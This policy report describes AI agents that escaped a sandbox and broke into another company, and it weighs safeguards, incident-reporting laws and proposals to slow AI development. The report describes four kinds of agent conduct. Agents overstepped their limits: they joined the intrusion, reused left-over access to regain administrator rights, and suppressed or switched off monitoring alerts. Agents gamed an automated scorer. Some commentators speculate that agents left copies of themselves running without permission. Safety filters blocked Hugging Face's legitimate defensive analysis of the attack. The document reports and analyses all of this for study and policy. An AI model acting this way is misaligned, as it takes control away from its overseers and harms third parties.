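Other agents refused to take part. Many more questioned the attack, as Archer and Suhendra would expect of a general intelligence, but then joined it. One wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

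Their evidence has limits. They had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They judged whether agents understood that they were overstepping from samples of 10 to 30 records, and had no time to check the list of motives carefully. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

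In today's incidents, agents overreached to complete a task, and some sought access because it would be generally useful. The evidence doesn't show a lasting aim to gain power, but that offers limited reassurance because the superintelligence view doesn't require such an aim. A system that seizes a network to pass a test controls it whatever its motive, and a longer task would give it a reason to keep that control.

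### How close this came to loss of control

The July intrusion wasn't a loss of control under the strict definition, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model. The intrusion probably was a loss of control under the European Union's broader wording, which includes being unable to "reliably direct" a model. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, says that OpenAI lost control of its agents.

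The strict definition doesn't account for the eight days when nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. Most of the attackers, including the agents coordinating the others, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know what it was. So the attack lost most of its force before Hugging Face cut off the rest, apparently without anyone at OpenAI deciding to end it.

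Agents also built on earlier intrusions without sharing a lasting aim. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. This did not require any single agent to survive or make a long-term plan. Shutting down the agents that caused a problem may therefore not be enough if what they found remains available to later agents.

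Patel goes further. According to The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*, he wrote that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up copies of themselves inside OpenAI after 12 July that could keep running without permission. He claims only that this is possible given the evidence, and nobody has produced evidence that it happened. In June METR thought the agents it had studied were far from able to keep such copies running against a determined effort to remove them, although those agents may not have included OpenAI's research model. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew about and began rebuilding the affected systems. But the independent investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so for the following week outsiders have only OpenAI's account.

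## Which safeguards address which danger

Most safeguards apply either to the organisation that deploys an agent or to the company that trains the model. Those for deployers mainly prevent errors such as the letting agency's wrong notices and the deletion at PocketOS. Those for developers matter more for preventing loss of control, because the most capable models run inside AI companies before anyone else can use them. Incident reports and independent investigations could reduce both dangers, but existing reporting laws cover very little.

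### What a deployer can do

| Safeguard | How it works | Where it fails today | Against a far more capable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent's account can do only what the job needs | Some jobs need dangerous permissions, as payroll does | Works until the system breaks out or obtains another account |
| Approval for irreversible actions | The agent prepares the action and a person releases it | People stop reading after months of correct requests | The system may persuade the reviewer |
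| Tested backups | Staff keep a copy the agent can't reach and practise restoring it | A backup can't undo a payment, a leak or an injury | Restores data but not control |
| Staged autonomy | The agent gets more freedom after doing well under supervision | Rare errors may not appear while people are checking | The system may behave well until the checking stops |
| Liability and insurance | The deployer pays for harm, or pays a higher premium if it is careless | The firm can't pay, or victims don't know who harmed them | Compensation can't reverse a permanent loss of control |

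Requiring human approval only helps if people have time to read the requests. A clerk who has an hour a day for 300 requests can spend 12 seconds on each. If only ten involve irreversible actions and the rest go through automatically, the clerk has six minutes for each of the ten. But software outside the agent has to decide which actions are irreversible. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only a test copy, so a rule telling it to ask before doing anything irreversible might not have stopped it.

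A company also needs to know how old its latest backup is and how long a restoration takes. PocketOS learned both during an emergency, but a firm that practises restoring its data every month would already know them.

### Staged autonomy in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a state-approved pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

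These stages are good at catching common mistakes. If the AI got one patient in 20 wrong, the chance of at least one mistake among the first 100 patients would be above 99%. If it instead made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such mistake would be 90% over the first 100 patients and 61% over the first 500. The pilot would then probably reach its loosest stage before the physician had seen the problem.

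The physician wouldn't find it quickly through the weekly sample either. If the AI treated 200 patients a week and the physician checked 20 of them, the AI would make a serious mistake about every five weeks, and the physician would see roughly one a year.

The pilot still seems reasonable, because the short list limits the damage a mistake can do. The wrong cream usually causes irritation, while the wrong heart drug could kill someone, so the same stages would be much too short for heart drugs. A new model should also go back to the first stage, because the first 500 patients are evidence about the old model.

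Staged autonomy relies on an agent behaving the same way when people check it less. That is a fair assumption for an acne service, but a weaker one for models that often suspect they are being tested.

### What a developer can do

A developer can test a model before release and hold it back if the results are bad, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. This reduces both dangers, since a model that deceives people is unsafe to use at a letting agency as well as at an AI company. But a test before release comes too late to prevent harm from a model's use inside the company. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

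Internal testing therefore needs its own security, such as the closer monitoring and clearer stopping rules that OpenAI called for after the break-in. Developers can provide both without solving alignment. The agents must also be unable to interfere with the monitoring. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Narrow permissions would help here for the same reason they would have helped PocketOS.

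### Three bills in Congress

Developers currently make most of these decisions themselves. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to change that, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
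| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that a developer would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block models before internal or public use, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. But its approval requirement applies to releases, so it would do less about a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own use.

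SAFE AI addresses the danger from superintelligence most directly. Under the draft, the government could limit the growth of a company's capabilities, or what goes into developing its models, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let the government ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face.

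Its biggest weakness is the timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double five times in that period, and the longest will grow from 27 hours to about 860. Regulators would be starting work on systems very different from the ones Congress had in mind.

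### State and European law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three states require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers. Illinois also requires an independent audit every year.

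*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind California's law, SB 53. Companies know most about the technology, so the law lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. The report recommends stronger outside evaluation, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement. The penalties are small for a large developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

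SB 53 regulates how companies develop models, so it does very little about a letting agency whose AI agent sends notices unchecked. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on deployers, but mostly for uses it classes as high-risk, which include recruitment and credit scoring but not chasing late rent. A company that screens job applicants with AI has to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

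Ordinary law covers some of the harms that other safeguards miss. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Tenants who receive a mistaken demand from an AI agent could make a similar argument, but each has to notice the error and think it worth pursuing.

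### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

*An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) states that the Hugging Face intrusion would not have triggered reporting under the California, Illinois or New York laws, but gives no legal analysis. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) checks the incident against the text of the laws, which all define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way.

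The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the intrusion injured nobody. The fourth requires all of the following:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have just used every means available, without trying to hide it. The test was meant to bring out hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The third condition is the hardest to meet because the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the duty to report was "far from clear".

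METR later found that the agents mostly tried to fool an automated scorer. A scorer isn't a safety control, so this finding makes a duty slightly less likely. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the case against a duty when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception.

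So Bailey was probably right, but too certain. The dates of the state laws also matter. According to KPMG, California's law took effect in January 2026, but New York's won't until January 2027, and Illinois' governor signed its law only in July.

Even a mandatory report might have told the public very little. California gives a developer 15 days to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but KQED points out that this is not the same as telling the public. Illinois requires a report to include only the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

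European law was broader in this case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the intrusion reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the intrusion.

Few people now defend the gap in California's law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the intrusion a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

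Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report anything likely to change officials' understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, dangerous hacking ability or a security failure, even in models that the public can't use. They also warn against tying this duty to a company's own risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them, because the company could then avoid reporting by doing fewer assessments or doing them badly.

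These proposals apply to developers, but a similar rule could require large deployers to report how many tasks their agents carried out and how many went seriously wrong. Researchers could then calculate the rate of serious failures, which they can't do from the incident collections because those lack the total number of tasks.

### Finding out why an agent misbehaved

METR wants AI companies to log every case in which an agent clearly acts against its developer's or user's intentions, and to investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

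Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, and how the agents' reasoning changed. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause in training and check whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

This requires much more access than outsiders usually get. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing part of the training data to see what difference it makes. For example, researchers could train a model without the exercise in which OpenAI rewarded an agent for copying software, and see whether it still explores systems outside its tasks.

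A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner. Its team had six days at OpenAI. More time would help both sides of the dispute, because investigators could test whether better procedures would have been enough or whether training had produced a model that needed restraining.

Companies decide how much access to give, which is an obvious weakness. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. Bonta sued the company on 16 November, arguing that its risky practices are a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes to those practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from them. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published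 detailed technical and independent reports. If Bonta wins, developers will have a financial reason to secure their internal tests even where no law requires them to report a failure.

### The dispute over slowing development

If AI automates its own research in 2027, investigations that take months may not keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories argue that automated research could accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Society may then need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The tools for slowing down together don't exist yet, so the signatories want governments to start building them now, though they are not asking for an immediate pause.

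SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December, shows what such tools could look like. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits in the bill, which would start in April 2027 and apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. One would cap the share of computing power that a company may use for that research. The other would require a company to wait a set period after last changing a model before using it to automate research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

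A company could get around a cap on the share of its computers used for research by adding more computers. If it uses 60% for research and the law allows 40%, its research computing falls by a third at first, but returns to the old level once the company has 50% more computers. A cap on the total amount of research computing would avoid this, though regulators would still need a way to check what the computers were doing.

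Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed the employees' statement on the day it came out. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), he said that preaching AI doom and centralising oversight was more dangerous. Zuckerberg has a commercial interest, because Meta is trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A limit on how fast all companies may improve their AI could keep Meta behind, but a ceiling on capability could help it catch up. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement.

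Zuckerberg's objection deserves an answer whatever his interests are. A body that can stop AI development would have great power over who benefits from it, and the leading companies might help write its rules. Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the company's own draft federal bill would arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. This is a good reason not to let the companies alone design the tools for slowing AI, but a weaker reason to have no such tools, because a government would then have to improvise in an emergency.

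Another common objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that a domestic slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies would be training on the outputs of weaker American models, and would have less advanced methods and models to steal. This is plausible while China is behind, but the effect shrinks as it catches up, so the argument supports a short American slowdown better than a long one.

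Companies may also have a selfish reason to accept limits. In The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), John Thornhill argues that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could lead to a furious public backlash and excessive regulation.

### Where the two sides' policies conflict

The two sides agree on a good deal. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other groups in asking the Senate for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm signed, as did the consumer groups Consumer Reports and Public Citizen.

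SB 27 would let a developer sell a new model to customers at once but make it wait before using the model to speed up its own research. This makes sense if self-improvement is the main danger. Someone more worried about careless deployment would want customers, such as a letting agency, to wait until the developer's own staff had used the model for a while.

A slowdown would also delay the release of more reliable agents. If the letting agency had to wait an extra year for a model that would cut its 50 serious errors a year by three-quarters, about 37 more tenants would receive wrong notices. Supporters of the superintelligence view would consider that an acceptably small harm, and even supporters of the deployment view might accept it if they thought the agency would check less once it had a better model.

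If developers have to pay for damage from their models' unintended actions, as SAFE AI proposes, they have more reason to train cautious models, but deployers may take less care. Courts could reduce this problem by dividing liability, so that a company that gave its agent needless permissions would still pay a large share.

The sharpest conflict is over how many organisations should have powerful models, a dilemma that Narayanan and Kapoor described. Defenders may need them too. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack code. Bailey reports that Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Developers could switch off some filters for defenders whose identity they have verified. That would help Hugging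 Face in the next attack, but a company already under attack may not have time to apply, and it would still depend on a supplier that could refuse.
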